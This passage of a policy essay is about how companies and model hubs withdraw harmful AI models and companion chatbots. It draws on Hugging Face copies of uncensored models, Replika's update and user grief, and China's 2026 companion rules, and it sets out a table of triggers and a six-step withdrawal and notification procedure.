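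Closing the three busiest accounts that publish compressed copies would remove more files with far fewer decisions. But somebody else could compress the originals again, since much of the process is automatic. Closing the accounts would also affect people who have nothing to do with uncensored models, because one account holds more than 26,000 models and only a small share of them are uncensored. A hub should therefore remove individual copies along with their original, instead of closing whole accounts.

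Closing one popular hosted service would probably affect many more people than deleting thousands of model files. Talkie had 11 million monthly users, whereas the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) between them. Stars and monthly users measure different things, but the gap is very large. Venice's 77 applications are less than 5% of the total, but this share understates the importance of hosted services because people who share code on GitHub are unusually likely to run their own models.

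The rise in new applications also suggests that convenience matters more than the number of models. New applications grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the automated tool appeared and coincided with improvements to Ollama. Removing a few popular models from an easy installer could therefore do more than removing many obscure ones from Hugging Face.

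The study has important limits. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against human judgement, so its error rate is unknown. The researchers covered only Hugging Face and public projects on GitHub, leaving out Chinese hubs and private use, and GitHub's search returned at most 1,000 results per query. They also counted repositories instead of users, so a model that nobody downloads counts as much as a popular one.

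Their central claim, that removal doesn't meaningfully reduce availability, also needs more evidence. One of the three busiest copying accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says these models persist elsewhere but gives no count. A good test would be to search for all 936 and count how many are still easy to find.

Evidence from image models partly answers this question. When Civitai deleted its models of real people in 2025, at least 50,000 of them, users organised an effort to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under uninformative names. That is about a tenth of the deleted models, though others may have survived elsewhere. To find them, people also had to know about a separate website, which probably put off many casual users.

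Hugging Face could find such uploads automatically if Civitai shared its list. Each file has a digital fingerprint, called a hash, that stays the same when someone renames the file. Compressing a model changes the hash, so this method would find exact copies but miss most of the 8,164 that 10a Labs counted. To find those, a hub would have to rely on the parent model named on the page or compare the weights.

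### The harm of a sudden change

A withdrawal can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their character. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* used a 2023 change to the app as a natural experiment and found that many users felt their companion had become someone else. The more strongly they felt this, the more they mourned the old character and the less they valued the new one.

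People who take part in such research may be more attached than most users, so the findings don't show how many of Replika's users suffered badly. There was a similar reaction in China in July 2026, when new rules banned intimate relationships between minors and AI companions and told companies to limit emotional dependence. ByteDance and Alibaba disabled humanlike characters in their apps, and The Express Tribune reports a widespread backlash from users who had formed attachments. Two such reactions in different countries suggest that the response to Replika's changes wasn't peculiar to one app, although anger isn't a measure of harm.

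Replika eventually restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before the change. This addressed existing customers' complaints without offering the feature to new ones. However, some existing customers could have been minors, so its safety depended on the company's age checks.

If the Replika researchers are right that users feel loss because the character's identity changes, a company can do less harm by removing a specific behaviour while keeping the character's name, memory and manner, though the study didn't test this. A blunt refusal from a character that was affectionate the day before would probably be worse than a clear message from the company, outside the conversation, explaining what has changed.

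Advance notice of a withdrawal helps attached users but leaves the fault in place for longer. Suppose a service has 5,000 strongly attached users, and two weeks' notice would spare each of them one point of distress, or 5,000 points in total. Notice is then worth giving only if the fault does less than about 360 points of harm a day during those two weeks.

If characters sometimes forget a user's name, the company can easily wait before retiring them. But suppose they encourage ten users a day to kill themselves. Waiting would make sense only if each of those replies did less harm than 36 people losing their companion without warning, which is very hard to believe. The company should stop those replies at once, even if it gives notice before retiring the characters.

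Users' attachment to a chatbot can also be a reason to withdraw it sooner. The Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 was deeply attached to the character that encouraged him. A company that treats attachment only as a reason to delay withdrawal would leave some of the most vulnerable users exposed to the chatbot for longest.

### When to withdraw, and in what order

The author drew the triggers and steps below from these cases, and they are not an established standard. Legal orders come first where they apply. The signals come from monitoring a company already does.

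| Trigger | First step | Notice beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Stop the feature or model that produced it, in every country | None |
| Encouragement of suicide that testers can reproduce | Send such conversations to a safer model, or stop the chat and show a crisis message | None |
| Minors using adult features | Limit those features to people who have passed an age check | None |
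| False accusations against a real person | Block the claim, and stop offering the model as a source of facts | None |
| An update that weakens safeguards or changes characters | Return to the previous version | None |
| A legal duty that the company can't meet in one country | Stop new accounts there, then block access by the deadline | As much as the law allows |
| A model that is merely old or expensive to run | Set a closing date and offer a replacement | At least a month |

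One confirmed case is enough for the first trigger. For most of the others, a tester should try to reproduce the fault, since screenshots are easy to fake. Failing to reproduce it doesn't prove the fault is absent, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a fault occurs in one reply out of 20, a tester who makes 20 attempts has about a 36% chance of missing it.

A company could then proceed in six steps:

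1. **Contain the fault.** Choose the narrowest withdrawal that covers everyone at risk. If the danger is severe and the cause is unclear, switch off more than seems necessary and restore the safe parts later.
2. **Record what happened.** Save the model version, system prompt and filter settings before anyone changes them. Keep only the conversations that the investigation needs.
3. **Check the other routes.** The same model may be available through an app, a website, an API and a backup that takes over when the main model fails. Talkie's website and Gemma's API show how easily a withdrawal can leave one open.
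4. **Tell the people affected.** Users, developers and any company that relies on the model need different information.
5. **Repair and retest.** Repeat the requests that exposed the fault, along with the usual tests of forbidden and permitted content.
6. **Restore, widen or close.** Set a date for this decision in advance. If the repair has failed, withdraw more. If it has worked, bring the feature back for a small share of users first.

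A developer who rents a model can do most of this only by switching to another model, so they should test a replacement in advance. Without a tested replacement, they may keep a dangerous chatbot running because the only alternative is to close the whole service.

The procedure is different for someone who has published files. The uploader can delete them, ask other hubs and hosts to remove their copies, and publish a corrected version. A hub that removes a model should check its compressed copies and merged descendants on the same day, starting with the most downloaded. It should also say which rule the model broke. Hugging Face has not done this for the GLM-5.3 derivative, so other uploaders have to guess what they may publish.

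### What to tell users

A notice should appear outside the chat, so that users don't mistake it for something the character made up. It should state what has changed, when, why, and whether the change is permanent. "We have removed sexual role-play while we check users' ages, and expect to decide by 1 March" is much more useful than "we have updated our experience". If the company doesn't know whether a feature will return, it should say so.

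Users of a companion app should be able to download their conversations and their character's description, both before the chat closes and for a while afterward. Some will want the record as a memento, and others may use it to recreate the character on another service, possibly one with fewer safeguards. The company can't prevent this, but keeping harmless conversation available while it repairs the rest can make it less likely. The company should leave illegal material out of any download.

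The notice should include a crisis number for the user's country and a way to reach a person. Subscribers who lose a feature they paid for should get a refund without having to argue. A message from the character is a bad way to announce the change, because it could make the distress worse if the character begs the user to stay or describes its own death.

Developers need the exact name of the affected model, its shutdown date, a replacement they can test, and a description of the fault specific enough to check their own products against. A host could send this to its customers within minutes.

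Publishers of model weights usually have no list of who downloaded them, so the page for a withdrawn model should stay online after the files are removed, with a warning and a link to the corrected version. Developers who return for the documentation will then at least learn that they are running a faulty model.
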